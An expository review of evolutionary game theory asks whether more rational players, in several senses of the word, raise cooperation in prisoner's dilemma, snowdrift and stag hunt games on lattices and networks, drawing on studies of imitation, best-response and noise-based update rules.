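# Does greater player rationality promote cooperation in evolutionary games?

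## Games, updating rules and the meanings of "more rational"

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members play a game with one another and change their behaviour in response to the payoffs. The biologist John Maynard Smith brought game theory into biology in the 1970s. Economists had used the theory to work out what perfectly rational players would do. He treated payoffs as reproductive success, and replaced the player who chooses each action with some probability with a population in which some share of the members always takes that action. The members don't have to reason. Economists, physicists and social scientists later applied the same mathematics to people who copy and learn, and gave their model players varying amounts of intelligence. This raised the question of whether a population cooperates more when its members become more rational. Cooperation means, roughly,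 an act that benefits someone else at some loss or risk to the actor.

The answer depends on the game and on what "rational" means, and researchers use the word in at least six ways.

### Three dilemmas

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs are R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting on a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. Setting R = 1 and P = 0 leaves only T and S free to vary. The entries below are the row player's payoffs.

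| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 | S |
| **Player defects** | T | 0 |

*Promotion of cooperation on networks* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) varies S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2, and classifies the games by two tensions. If T is above 1, a player whose partner cooperates is tempted to defect. If S is below 0, a player who cooperates risks doing worse than under mutual defection.

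The prisoner's dilemma has both tensions. Defection gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so two rational players both defect and earn 0 each, instead of the 1 each they would get by cooperating. A common special case is the donation game, in which a cooperator bears a cost c to give the partner a benefit b. Its one parameter is the benefit-to-cost ratio r = b/c. In the scaling used here, T = r/(r − 1) and S = −1/(r − 1), so both tensions weaken as r grows.

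In the snowdrift game, players are still tempted to defect against a cooperator, but they no longer gain by defecting against a defector. Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each would rather the other shovelled, but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck, so the best reply is the opposite of the partner's move. When two rational players cannot tell who will give way, there is a symmetric solution in which each cooperates with a certain probability.

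The stag hunt has only the risk. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone, so the best reply is to do whatever the partner does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing its move alone. Mutual cooperation is the efficient equilibrium because it gives both players a higher payoff. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the best reply to a partner equally likely to cooperate or defect, so mutual cooperation is risk-dominant only if 1 + S exceeds T. Perfect rationality does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game* (2025) points out that the standard economic assumptions, that all players are rational and all know it, do not explain why they would coordinate on cooperation.

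### What a population does without reasoning

Let x be the share of cooperators in a very large well-mixed population, one in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A cooperator earns $f_C = x + S(1-x)$ on average and a defector earns $f_D = Tx$. The replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, makes the more successful type grow at the expense of the other:

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(f_C - f_D), \qquad f_C - f_D = S - (S+T-1)\,x.$$

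The payoff difference is a straight line in x. It starts at S when cooperators are absent and ends at 1 − T when everyone cooperates, and the signs of those two ends decide everything. In the prisoner's dilemma both are negative, so cooperators always lose ground and finally vanish. In the snowdrift game the line starts positive and ends negative, crossing zero at

$$x = \frac{S}{S+T-1}.$$

Cooperators do better than defectors when their share is below this mixed point and worse when it is above, so the population settles there from any mixed start. With T = 1.6 and S = 0.4, for example, 40% end up cooperating. The stag hunt has the same formula with the signs reversed, so its mixed point is a tipping point. With T = 0.6 and S = −0.8, that point is two-thirds. A population that starts with a larger share of cooperators reaches full cooperation, and one that starts with a smaller share ends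 up with no cooperators.

Under the replicator equation, individuals calculate nothing, yet the population ends up where rational players would. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) explain in *Evolutionary game theory* that every stable rest point of the equation is a Nash equilibrium. Extra rationality should therefore make little difference in this idealised setting, except perhaps in the stag hunt, where the outcome depends on the starting density (the initial share of cooperators).

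The equation assumes an infinite population, random meetings, no mutation, and growth in proportion to payoff differences. Roca and colleagues note that the exact way players revise their behaviour generally doesn't affect the outcome in a well-mixed population, but it becomes crucial once players have fixed neighbours. That is why so much of the work on this question studies games on networks.

### Who meets whom

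On a network, each player occupies a node and plays only with the players linked to it, its neighbours. It usually makes the same move against all of them and adds up its payoffs. The simplest network is the square lattice, a grid on which each player has four neighbours, or eight if diagonals count. A random network links players by chance. Researchers often use a version in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, because comparing it with a lattice separates the effect of spatial layout from the effect of having few partners. In a scale-free network, most players have a few links and a small number, called hubs, have very many. Barabási and Albert's method builds such a network by adding players one at a time, each more likely to link to players who already have many links.

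Networks also differ in clustering, the proportion of possible links among a player's neighbours that exist. On the four-neighbour lattice, none of a player's neighbours are linked to each other, so clustering is zero. On the eight-neighbour lattice, 12 of the 28 pairs are linked, so clustering is about 0.43. Clustering matters because cooperators who share neighbours can survive by keeping one another's earnings up, which is called network reciprocity.

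### How players revise their moves

An update rule is the procedure by which a player revises its strategy, and most of the literature uses one of four. Here $W_i$ is player i's payoff in the last round and k is its number of neighbours.

Under proportional imitation, player i looks at one neighbour j, picked at random, and copies j's strategy with probability

$$p = \frac{W_j - W_i}{\Phi} \quad \text{if } W_j > W_i, \qquad p = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

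The constant Φ is the largest payoff gap the game allows, which keeps p between 0 and 1. The player needs to know its own earnings and one neighbour's earnings and move, but not the rules of the game. Szabó and Fáth's review, *Evolutionary games on graphs*, derives the replicator equation from this behaviour in a large well-mixed population. The economist Karl Schlag proved that the rule is optimal under certain limits on what a player can find out.

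Unconditional imitation is blunter. The player finds the neighbour with the highest payoff and copies it if that payoff exceeds its own:

$$s_i \leftarrow s_{j^*}, \quad j^* = \arg\max_j W_j, \quad \text{if } W_{j^*} > W_i.$$

This rule requires players to know every neighbour's earnings, and it involves no randomness. Martin Nowak and Robert May used it in 1992 in the simulations that started research on spatial games.

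The Fermi rule goes back to a single random neighbour but makes copying a matter of degree:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(W_j - W_i)/K}}.$$

Here K is the noise, which *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (2026) describes as the uncertainty in adopting strategies. The inverse of K, often written β, is the intensity of selection. If the neighbour earned 0.5 more, the player copies it 99% of the time with K = 0.1, but only 62% of the time with K = 1. Unlike proportional imitation, this rule also allows a player to copy someone who earned less. With K = 1 and a neighbour who earned 0.5 less, this happens in 38% of comparisons.

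Myopic best response has nothing to do with copying. The player takes its neighbours' last moves as given and works out which of its own actions would have paid more against them. If n of its k neighbours cooperated, it cooperates when

$$n + S(k-n) > Tn.$$

Dividing by k gives the same straight line as before, with the local share n/k in place of x. A player therefore cooperates in a stag hunt when its local share of cooperators is above the mixed point, and in a snowdrift game when that share is below it. In a prisoner's dilemma, it never cooperates. The player must know the payoff table and its neighbours' actions, but not their payoffs. The rule is myopic because the player ignores how the neighbours will react.

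A noisy version, the logit rule, chooses action s with probability proportional to $e^{U_s/K}$, where $U_s$ is the payoff s would earn against the neighbours' current moves. For two actions this reduces to the Fermi formula, which has probably caused some confusion, because the Fermi rule uses the difference between a neighbour's payoff and the player's own, while the logit rule uses the difference between the payoffs the player's own two actions would earn.

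In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) use this difference to classify updating rules. They call a rule extrinsic if players look at the success of others, and intrinsic if they look at their own possible payoffs or aspirations. They argue that in a population whose members differ, an extrinsic rule can lead a player to copy a move that earned a neighbour a high payoff but will lower the player's own.

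Copying also cannot bring back a strategy that nobody uses any more. Once the last cooperator has gone, players have only defectors to imitate, and the population keeps defecting unless mutation reintroduces cooperation. A best-responding player considers every possible action, whether or not anyone is using it. In an all-defecting snowdrift population, such a player cooperates because cooperating yields S, which is greater than the 0 from defecting. In an all-defecting prisoner's dilemma, the player still defects because defection is the better reply.

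### Six things "more rational" can mean

The simplest way to make a model player more rational is to reduce the noise in its choices. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) and *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function* (2024) both call the parameter β of the logit rule the "rationality level". At zero the player chooses at random, and as β grows without limit it always picks the best reply. Other researchers also apply the word to imitation. In *Asymmetric Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on BA Scale-Free Network* (2024), players under the Fermi rule become "fully rational" as the noise approaches zero, although they only copy players who earned more. Rationality in this sense is only how precisely a player responds to payoffs, regardless of which payoffs those are.

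Switching from copying to optimising is a separate step, and the literature disagrees about how large it is. Roca and colleagues present best response as the next stage of sophistication after imitation. Takesue (2026), in *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas*, uses the same rule to model bounded rationality, because the player optimises using only current information about its neighbours. Both descriptions are fair, since the player reasons more than an imitator does but doesn't look beyond the next move.

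A third ability is foresight, measured by the horizon h, the number of future rounds a player takes into account. Roca and colleagues write that there is "no hope for classical game theory" in explaining cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because that theory assumes perfect rationality. This is right for a single encounter but too strong for players who meet indefinitely and care enough about later rounds, since a rational player may then cooperate for fear of retaliation.

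Players may also reason about how others reason. In level-k models, a level-1 player best-responds to someone who does not think strategically, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) uses separate parameters for the depth of reasoning (k) and for errors in it ("cognitive noise"). When reasoning was more accurate, deeper reasoners did well enough for k = 2 to become the most common level. Players' beliefs about each other's rationality also matter. Szabó and Fáth recount a 1982 result of David Kreps and colleagues, in which fully rational players cooperate for most of a long but finite prisoner's dilemma, provided each suspects that the other might not be rational.

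The remaining two senses are knowing more and choosing consistently. *Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games* (2017) identifies the information players use as the essential difference between imitators and optimisers. Changing the rule therefore often changes what players know as well, and a comparison between rules does not by itself show which change produced the result. Choosing consistently, the economist's minimal notion of rationality, means having a ranking of outcomes and acting on it, though the ranking need not match the payoffs in the table. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, model players who choose rationally according to a distorted, subjective view of what they earn. Such players are perfectly consistent but can look foolish when judged by the objective payoffs.

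A player can be more rational in one sense without being more rational in another. Take the snowdrift game with T = 1.6 and S = 0.4, and a defector on a four-neighbour lattice whose neighbours all defect too. It earns 0, while one of its neighbours has a cooperator on its far side and earns 1.6. Under the Fermi rule, reducing the noise to zero makes the player certain to copy this richer neighbour whenever it compares itself with it, but the neighbour also defects, so nothing changes. A best-responding player would cooperate instead, earning 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. With a noise of K = 1.6, however, it would optimise imprecisely and still pick the worse action 27% of the time. Even with zero noise, if all four neighbours switch to cooperation at the same moment as the player, it earns 4 instead of the 6.4 it would have earned by defecting. Only foresight, or some reasoning about what the neighbours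 were about to do, could have led it to keep defecting.

### What counts as promoting cooperation

The most direct measure is the share of cooperators once the population has settled, compared with the share in a well-mixed population from the same start. Theorists of finite populations more often ask whether cooperation can spread when it is rare. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, give the standard criterion. One cooperator starts at a random place among N − 1 defectors. If payoffs had no influence, its strategy would take over with probability 1/N, so selection favours cooperation when the probability is higher than that. This is a low bar, because in a population of 100 a cooperator whose strategy takes over only 2% of the time has twice the probability required. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (2026)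 therefore also tests whether a lone cooperator among defectors is more likely to take over than a lone defector among cooperators.

A takeover is permanent under copying rules, because a uniform population stays uniform, but not under rules that can reintroduce a lost strategy. Takeover probabilities therefore suit only the first kind. To compare the two kinds, Foster and colleagues add a little mutation to the copying rules and measure the long-run share of cooperators under every rule.

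One can also measure how wide a range of payoffs, or how many starting densities, lead a population to cooperate. The conclusion can reverse depending on which games the range includes. Roca and colleagues show that on an eight-neighbour lattice, proportional imitation lowers cooperation in the snowdrift game but greatly enlarges the region of stag hunts that end in cooperation. They call for far more specific claims about promoting cooperation, and *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) similarly concludes that a model has to match the game, dynamics and population structure of the problem being studied.

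More cooperation is not always better for the population, either. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) makes this point about rewards and punishments, whose costs can cancel out the gains from extra cooperation. Even without such costs, in a snowdrift game with T = 1.8 and S = 0.5, a cooperator and a defector together earn 2.3, more than the 2 that a pair of cooperators earns, so the average payoff in a well-mixed population peaks when about 88% cooperate.

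## Copying successful neighbours

The main argument for unsophisticated players comes from models in which players only copy others. In Nowak and May's 1992 simulations, players on a square lattice play a prisoner's dilemma with their eight neighbours, and each player either cooperates with all of them or defects against all of them. All players then update their strategies simultaneously by unconditional imitation, without memory or planning. In a well-mixed population the same payoffs lead to universal defection, but on the lattice cooperators survived in large numbers over much of the range of T that Nowak and May tried.

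They chose an easy prisoner's dilemma. With S = 0, a cooperator who meets a defector earns no less than under mutual defection, so the game lies on the boundary with the snowdrift game and only the temptation T matters. Many later studies of copying on lattices also use S = 0.

Much of what happens follows from earnings along a straight border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors. A cooperator on the border has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while the defector opposite has three and earns 3T. Border cooperators never switch, because each has a neighbour further inside the block who earns 8. Border defectors have no such neighbour behind them, so they copy the cooperators opposite whenever 5 is greater than 3T, which means T is below 5/3. The cooperators' block then grows by a row each round.

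In the version that Nowak and May analysed most thoroughly, players also played against themselves, which gave a cooperator an extra 1 and a defector nothing. This raises the limit for a straight border to T = 2. But above T = 9/5, a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns more than the 9 that a cooperator earns deep inside a block. Between these two values, according to Szabó and Tőke's *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, cooperators advance along straight borders while defectors advance along ragged ones.

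Self-play makes a very large difference to cooperators' survival. Szabó and Tőke also included it when they replaced unconditional imitation with the Fermi rule on a four-neighbour lattice, and at K = 0.1 cooperators survived up to T = 1.85. In *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas*, Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó (2009) put the limit without self-play at about T = 1.08 for the most favourable K.

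### What copying costs the copier

*Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi, 2018) uses a small example to show how cooperation spreads. The example is a donation game on a four-neighbour lattice, with the cost set to 1 so that the benefit equals r. Four cooperators form a two-by-two block surrounded by defectors. Each cooperator receives help from two neighbours and pays to help all four, so it earns 2r − 4. A defector bordering the block receives help from one cooperator and earns r. The cooperators therefore earn more than these defectors if r is greater than 4.

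Suppose a bordering defector notices this and copies the cooperators. It still has only one cooperating neighbour, but it now loses 1 for each of its four neighbours, so its payoff falls to r − 4. With r = 5, the cooperators earn 6, and copying them cuts the defector's payoff from 5 to 1. Its four neighbours gain 5 each, so the population gains 16 overall. Cooperation spreads here because the copier attributes the cooperators' higher payoff to their strategy, when it comes from having more cooperating neighbours.

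Copying always leaves a defector 4 worse off than it could have been, but simultaneous updating hides this loss. Under unconditional imitation, all eight bordering defectors copy in the same round, and each then has two cooperating neighbours and earns 6, up from 5. Any one of them would have earned 10 by continuing to defect while the other seven switched.

The mistake grows with the number of neighbours. In a second example, a cooperator whose other neighbours all cooperate is linked to a defector whose other neighbours all defect. If both have ten neighbours and r = 2, the cooperator earns 8 and the defector earns 2. If the defector copies the cooperator, its payoff falls to −8. It switches back when it next compares itself with one of its defecting neighbours, and it can keep alternating indefinitely. Dercole and colleagues conclude that copying a more successful neighbour is irrational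 on any network where the two have different partners, which is nearly always the case on a sparse network.

### The rule that r must exceed the number of neighbours

The threshold of 4 in the two-by-two example equals the number of neighbours. Compare a cooperator who has m cooperating neighbours with a defector who has one fewer. The cooperator is ahead if

$$mr - k > (m-1)r, \quad \text{that is, if } r > k.$$

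The benefit from one additional cooperating partner has to exceed what a cooperator gives up by helping all k neighbours. On an eight-neighbour lattice, a two-by-two block of cooperators does better than all the defectors around it if r is greater than 8.

In 2006 Hisashi Ohtsuki, Nowak and colleagues derived r > k as a general condition for cooperation, which became the best-known result about copying on networks. The condition assumes a large network in which everyone has k neighbours, and it uses the 1/N criterion for a lone cooperator. Dercole and colleagues note that later work extended it to networks where players have different numbers of neighbours, by replacing k with the average.

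Two further assumptions matter more. The first is weak selection, which means that payoffs have only a marginal influence on who copies whom. The rule therefore describes players who copy almost at random, and it can't be applied to players who reliably copy their most successful neighbour, which is called unconditional imitation. On an eight-neighbour lattice, each cooperator along a straight border earns 5r − 8 and each defector facing them earns 3r. Under unconditional imitation the cooperators therefore advance when r is greater than 4, whereas the rule requires r to be greater than 8.

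The second is the order of events. The rule assumes death–birth updating, in which a randomly chosen player gives up its strategy and its neighbours compete to replace it, with chances that rise with their payoffs. Under birth–death updating, a successful player is chosen first and then replaces a random neighbour, and Ohtsuki and colleagues found that selection never favours cooperation. Ohtsuki and Nowak later worked out how the condition changes with the rule. Under weak selection, a random network acts like a well-mixed population that plays a slightly different game, with S + Δ in place of S and T − Δ in place of T. For death–birth updating,

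$$\Delta = \frac{k + S - (T-1)}{(k+1)(k-2)}.$$

Cooperation wins the altered donation game if Δ is greater than 1/(r − 1), which simplifies to r > k. If the player's own payoff also enters the competition, the condition becomes r > k + 2. (Roca and colleagues reproduce both formulas, apparently with the labels exchanged.) For pairwise comparison, which includes the Fermi rule,

$$\Delta = \frac{S - (T-1)}{k-2}.$$

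This is negative in every prisoner's dilemma, so no value of r is large enough.

The direction of copying still matters when selection is stronger. Using the Fermi formula with K = 0.3, Wu and Holme (2009), in *Effects of strategy-migration direction and noise in the evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma*, compared players who consider adopting a random neighbour's strategy with players who try to impose their own on one. Cooperation was higher, and survived a greater temptation to defect, when players adopted strategies than when they imposed them.

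### Where the lattice effect disappears

Nowak and May's finding led many researchers to believe that spatial structure promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma whatever the update rule. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* disputes this claim. An earlier survey by Christoph Hauert had supported it, but its simulations of random copying rules ran for less than a tenth of the time the population needed to settle.

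Roca and colleagues simulated 10,000 players for 10,000 rounds in each game. The effect in the prisoner's dilemma almost vanished when players used proportional imitation. *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009), a follow-up by the same group, gives the final share of cooperators, averaged over all the games of each type. The table shows these averages when half the population cooperates at the start and players have eight neighbours (on average, in the scale-free network). The well-mixed column follows from the replicator equation.

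| | Well-mixed | Lattice, proportional imitation | Lattice, unconditional imitation | Scale-free, proportional imitation | Scale-free, unconditional imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 4% | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| Snowdrift game | 50% | 41% | 61% | 84% | 93% |
| Stag hunt | 50% | 83% | 95% | 62% | 64% |

Even with unconditional imitation, most of the prisoner's dilemmas in this range end in defection on the lattice. Nowak and May's games lie along the edge of the range, where cooperation is easiest. The lattice helps cooperation far more in the stag hunt, under both rules. In the snowdrift game it helps cooperation under one rule and reduces it under the other, which explains an apparent contradiction between earlier studies that the next section discusses.

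The rules have different effects because they differ in how many neighbours a border cooperator looks at. An unconditional imitator looks at all of them, so it always finds the prosperous cooperator behind it. A proportional imitator looks at one at random, which on a straight border is a defector three times in eight. If that defector is earning more, the cooperator may switch. Borders then become ragged, and blocks of cooperators lose the protection that their interior gave them.

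Clustering also matters. Roca and colleagues got almost the same results on four-neighbour lattices, which have no clustering, as on random networks with four links per player. The differences were large on lattices with six or eight neighbours, which are clustered. With unconditional imitation, only the clustered lattices substantially increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift game, so having few partners is not enough.

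Whether players revise their strategies simultaneously or one at a time matters less than people had feared. Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance objected in 1993 that cooperation disappeared in one of Nowak and May's games if players revised one at a time. Roca and colleagues found that this game belongs to a small region where timing matters, made up mostly of snowdrift games, with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3. Under proportional imitation, both kinds of timing gave virtually identical results.

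Scale-free networks help cooperation through a different mechanism. A hub gets a high payoff because it has many partners, so its neighbours copy it. A defecting hub's payoff then collapses as its neighbours become defectors, while a cooperating hub's payoff grows as its neighbours become cooperators. This works when a cooperator gains from every additional neighbour, even a defecting one, which requires S to be above 0, so the benefit is mostly confined to the snowdrift game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the ranking of the two rules reverses, and players who reliably copy their best neighbour cooperate less than those who copy haphazardly.

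### Copying more precisely

Unconditional and proportional imitation differ in several ways. The Fermi rule allows a cleaner test because researchers can vary only the noise K.

Wu and Holme did this with S = 0. On the four-neighbour lattice, with T at 1.02 or 1.045, cooperation was highest at a K of about 0.3 and died out as K approached zero. (At very high K players copy blindly and half the population cooperates, but by then payoffs have stopped mattering.)

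Some noise helps cooperation because it nearly cancels the tiny lead of the highest-earning defectors at a border, while mostly preserving the larger advantage that border cooperators have on average. A cooperator who touches a defector has at most three cooperating neighbours and earns at most 3. A defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 3.06 if T = 1.02. A cooperator earning 3 who compares itself with this defector copies it 99.8% of the time when K = 0.01, but only 55% of the time when K = 0.3. Even at K = 0.3, a player has a 97% chance of copying a neighbour whose payoff is higher by 1.

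K affects cooperation differently on lattices with overlapping triangles. The usual example is the kagome lattice, in which triangles meet at their corners. Each player again has four neighbours, but they form two linked pairs. Szolnoki and colleagues report that cooperators on this lattice can survive up to T = 1.5 when K is close to zero, and that this limit falls steadily towards 1 as K rises. On the square lattice, the limit is 1 at both extremes of K and peaks at 1.08 in between.

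The value 1.5 comes from comparing payoffs as a cluster of cooperators grows. Let three cooperators fill one triangle, so that each earns 2. A defector next to one of them earns T and switches to cooperation by copying that neighbour. The newcomer and the cooperator it copied now share a second triangle with a remaining defector. This defector has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2T, while the copied cooperator has three and earns 3. If T is below 1.5, the defector earns less and can copy the cooperator, while the cooperator has no reason to copy the defector. On the square lattice, the newcomer also leaves a defector with two cooperating neighbours, in the corner between itself and the two-by-two block. But the block member next to this defector has only two cooperating neighbours and earns 2, which is less than 2T, so with precise copying the block starts to lose members.

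Precise copying helps cooperation on the kagome lattice but destroys it on another lattice where players also have four neighbours. The kagome result also depends on the temptation to defect, T. When T is between 1 and about 1.18, the share of cooperators is highest at an intermediate noise level K. At higher T, the only peak is near K = 0.

### Why low noise is not rationality

Wu and Holme write of "complete rationality" as K goes to zero, and Szabó and Tőke introduce K "to permit irrational choices". These terms are accurate only if copying whoever earned more is rational, which it often isn't in the prisoner's dilemma.

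The earlier defector, who earns 5 beside a cooperator who earns 6, copies the cooperator in 73% of comparisons under the Fermi rule with K = 1, and practically always with K = 0.1. Each time it does, its payoff falls from 5 to 1. A player who instead compared the payoffs of its own two options would defect 98% of the time under the logit rule with K = 1, and practically always with K = 0.1. Reducing the noise therefore pushes the copier towards cooperation and the optimiser towards defection. A finding that cooperation rises or falls with K under the Fermi rule is weak evidence of what better reasoning would do.

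*Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games* (2009) first reported that when players can also copy each other's level of precision, a single level survives, close to the one that gives the most cooperation. Szolnoki and colleagues then studied this in detail. In their model, each player has its own K. When it compares itself with a neighbour, it may adopt the neighbour's strategy, the neighbour's K, both or neither, with the same Fermi probability for each. On a square lattice with T = 1.05 and five initial values of K, an intermediate value, slightly below the one that maximises cooperation, took over after about 1,000 rounds.

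On the kagome lattice, the outcome depended on the temptation, T. At high T, the lowest available K took over. At T = 1.1, K could end up near zero or at 0.21. It ended up near zero only if all the initial values were below about 0.04, and at 0.21 when they covered the whole range. Selection among copiers therefore does not generally favour maximum precision. Selection on K also requires both cooperators and defectors, because once either type has died out, everyone earns the same and the values of K drift at random.

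Cooperation also depends on which players copy precisely. In *Diversity of rationality affects cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2008) made each player's noise proportional to a power β of its number of neighbours on a scale-free network, while holding the average noise fixed. With β = 0, all players are equally noisy, and cooperation dominated at an average noise of 1 but fell sharply at higher levels. With β = −1, the hubs copy precisely while players with few links copy noisily, and cooperation survived even at an average noise of 60. As β rose above zero, cooperators nearly vanished in what the paper calls a "cooperation crisis", then recovered.

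Cooperation fell at values of β that gave players with a middling number of links the most noise. A cooperating hub normally sustains cooperation around it because its less successful neighbours copy it. Noisy players in the middle fail to copy the hubs above them and sometimes copy the poorer players below, so defection spreads into groups of cooperators. At still higher β, nearly all the noise is in the few largest hubs. Their neighbours copy precisely, and cooperation returns. Chen and colleagues base this explanation on an approximation they call qualitative, but the simulations clearly show these changes in cooperation. Because the effect of noise depends on which players have it, a population's average precision is a poor guide to how much it cooperates.

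### How many cooperators there are at the start

Simulations usually begin with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. Tanimoto (2015) warns in *The impact of initial cooperation fraction on the evolutionary fate* that this convention can mislead. He found that the effect of the starting share of cooperators depends on whether updating is deterministic or random, and on whether all players in the network have the same number of links. Shigaki, Wang and colleagues (2013), from the same group, had earlier found in *Effect of Initial Fraction of Cooperators on Cooperative Behavior* that a fairly low starting share can lead to more cooperation than a high one.

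Chen, Zhang and Li (2026) seem to have found otherwise in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, a lattice study that used the Fermi rule with K = 0.01 and four neighbours. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperation reached about 35% whatever the starting share of cooperators, and the same kind of mixed pattern formed whether cooperators started scattered at random or packed into a central block. In their snowdrift game with T = 3.5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, populations that began with more than about 15% cooperators settled near 20% cooperation, and the others settled near 4%.

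However, this is not a like-for-like test, because the payoffs in the model change with the level of cooperation and reverse completely when nobody cooperates. In what the paper labels a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating becomes the better choice whenever less than half the population cooperates. A well-mixed population playing this game ends up at 50% cooperation from any starting mix of cooperators and defectors. The common end point therefore comes from the feedback in the payoffs, and the lattice lowers the final level of cooperation.

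Szabó and Tőke provide better evidence that the starting pattern can be irrelevant, since their payoffs are fixed. In Nowak and May's deterministic model on the four-neighbour lattice, small gangs of defectors can stay frozen in place for T between 1 and 4/3, so the final number of gangs depends on how many the initial pattern contained. With random comparisons and some noise, the gangs move around and can merge, split or die out. After long enough, the state of the population no longer depends on the initial pattern. For T only slightly above 1, the gangs disappear and everyone cooperates, which can't happen in the deterministic version if frozen gangs are there at the start.

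Other kinds of noise may have the same effect. When Ogasawara, Tanimoto and colleagues (2014) had players occasionally make the wrong move, cooperation rose and no longer depended on the starting share of cooperators.

In the stag hunt the pattern is reversed. Roca and colleagues started eight-neighbour lattices with one-third, one-half and two-thirds cooperators. Under unconditional imitation, the boundary between games that ended in full cooperation and games that ended in full defection was the same for all three starting shares. A single two-by-three block of cooperators can grow to fill the lattice because its border is straight enough, and a large random population almost always contains such a block, even if cooperators are a minority. Under proportional imitation, where copying is random, borders are ragged, no particular small block is certain to spread, and the boundary shifted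 with the starting share. The conflicting findings are therefore compatible, because random copying removes the effect of the starting share in games where cooperators and defectors can coexist, but not in games like the stag hunt, where one strategy must take over.

### When copying rules compete

If cooperation on lattices depends so much on unconditional imitation, it matters whether players who use that rule can compete with players who don't. In *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Moyano and Sánchez (2008) tested this on a four-neighbour lattice with unconditional imitation, proportional imitation and the Moran rule. Under the Moran rule, a player picks a neighbour to copy with probability proportional to the neighbour's payoff, so it sometimes copies one who did worse than itself.

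The first experiment mixed two rules in one population and let players change their strategies but not their rules. Adding proportional imitators to a population of unconditional imitators lowered cooperation at every T above 1, and even 1% of them had a similar effect. Proportional imitators all ended up defecting when they were alone on this lattice, but some cooperated when mixed with unconditional imitators.

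Next, players who copied a neighbour's strategy also adopted that neighbour's update rule. Unconditional imitation usually beat the Moran rule. In one run with T = 1.2, 12% of players used unconditional imitation at the start and all of them did by the end, with about three-quarters cooperating. When the rules were held fixed, cooperators in the same mixture had died out after about 300 rounds. But proportional imitation beat both other rules in most cases, and the populations it took over cooperated about as little as if everyone had used it from the start. Moyano and Sánchez had said in advance that such an outcome would make it difficult to argue that networks promote cooperation. Their populations with mixed rules still cooperated over part of the range, which well-mixed populations never do.

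Proportional imitation seems to win largely through inertia, because its users often don't copy even a richer neighbour and so seldom give up the rule. Moyano and Sánchez checked this by slowing down the Moran players, who beat the proportional imitators when they revised only once in 100 rounds, but not when they revised once in 10. Inertia can't be the full explanation, because slowed-down unconditional imitators failed to displace normal ones. Still, inertia can help a rule win whatever the rule does for its users' payoffs. This probably explains the contrast with the experiments on evolving K, where precision could spread separately from strategy and the surviving value was close to the best one for cooperation.

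Letting each player switch between imitation rules has a very different effect from mixing players who follow different rules. In the *Imperfect Imitation* experiments, every player used proportional imitation with probability ρ and unconditional imitation otherwise. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.1 and S = −0.7 on an eight-neighbour lattice, either rule alone led to full defection, but almost everyone cooperated over a wide range of intermediate ρ.

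The explanation again lies at the border. On a straight border in this game, cooperators earn 2.9 and the defectors opposite earn 3.3, so unconditional imitation alone leaves the border frozen. Occasional proportional imitation can unfreeze it. Suppose a border cooperator uses proportional imitation and copies a defector. The defectors nearby then have one fewer cooperator to exploit and earn only 2.2. If one of them also uses proportional imitation, it may copy a cooperator further along who still earns 2.9, which puts a cooperator on the defectors' side. The cooperator behind this new one now has six cooperating neighbours and earns 4.6, while the defector in front of it earns 4.4. Defectors along the border then switch one after another through unconditional imitation.

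The gain is smaller when averaged over all prisoner's dilemmas. On the lattice, cooperation rose from 20% with pure unconditional imitation to 25% with ρ = 0.1. On scale-free networks, the best mixtures reached 34% cooperation, compared with 5% and 13% for the two pure rules. The mechanism still worked when the researchers replaced proportional imitation with other random copying rules, including copying any neighbour, provided players did so rarely.

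Players can also copy from groups. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied public goods games in *When groups attract*. In these games, each cooperator contributes 1 to a pool, the pool is multiplied by a factor, and the group shares the result equally. Each player belongs to several groups. Under one rule, a player picks one of its groups at random and favours the members who earned most. Under another, it favours the most successful group and copies any member. Under a third, it favours both the most successful group and the members who earned most within it.

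Cooperation had the best chance when players copied any member of a successful group, and the worst when they copied successful individuals. In a single game, every defector earns exactly 1 more than every cooperator in the same group, but groups with more cooperators earn more on average. Cooperation therefore looks more successful to players who compare groups, while defection looks more successful to those who compare individuals within a group. When the rules could spread along with the strategies, cooperators most often held the group-based rule. The differences were moderate. In one network of co-authors, cooperators with that rule made up 15% of the population, compared with 13% for cooperators with each of the other rules. These calculations assume weak selection and occasional random changes of strategy and rule.

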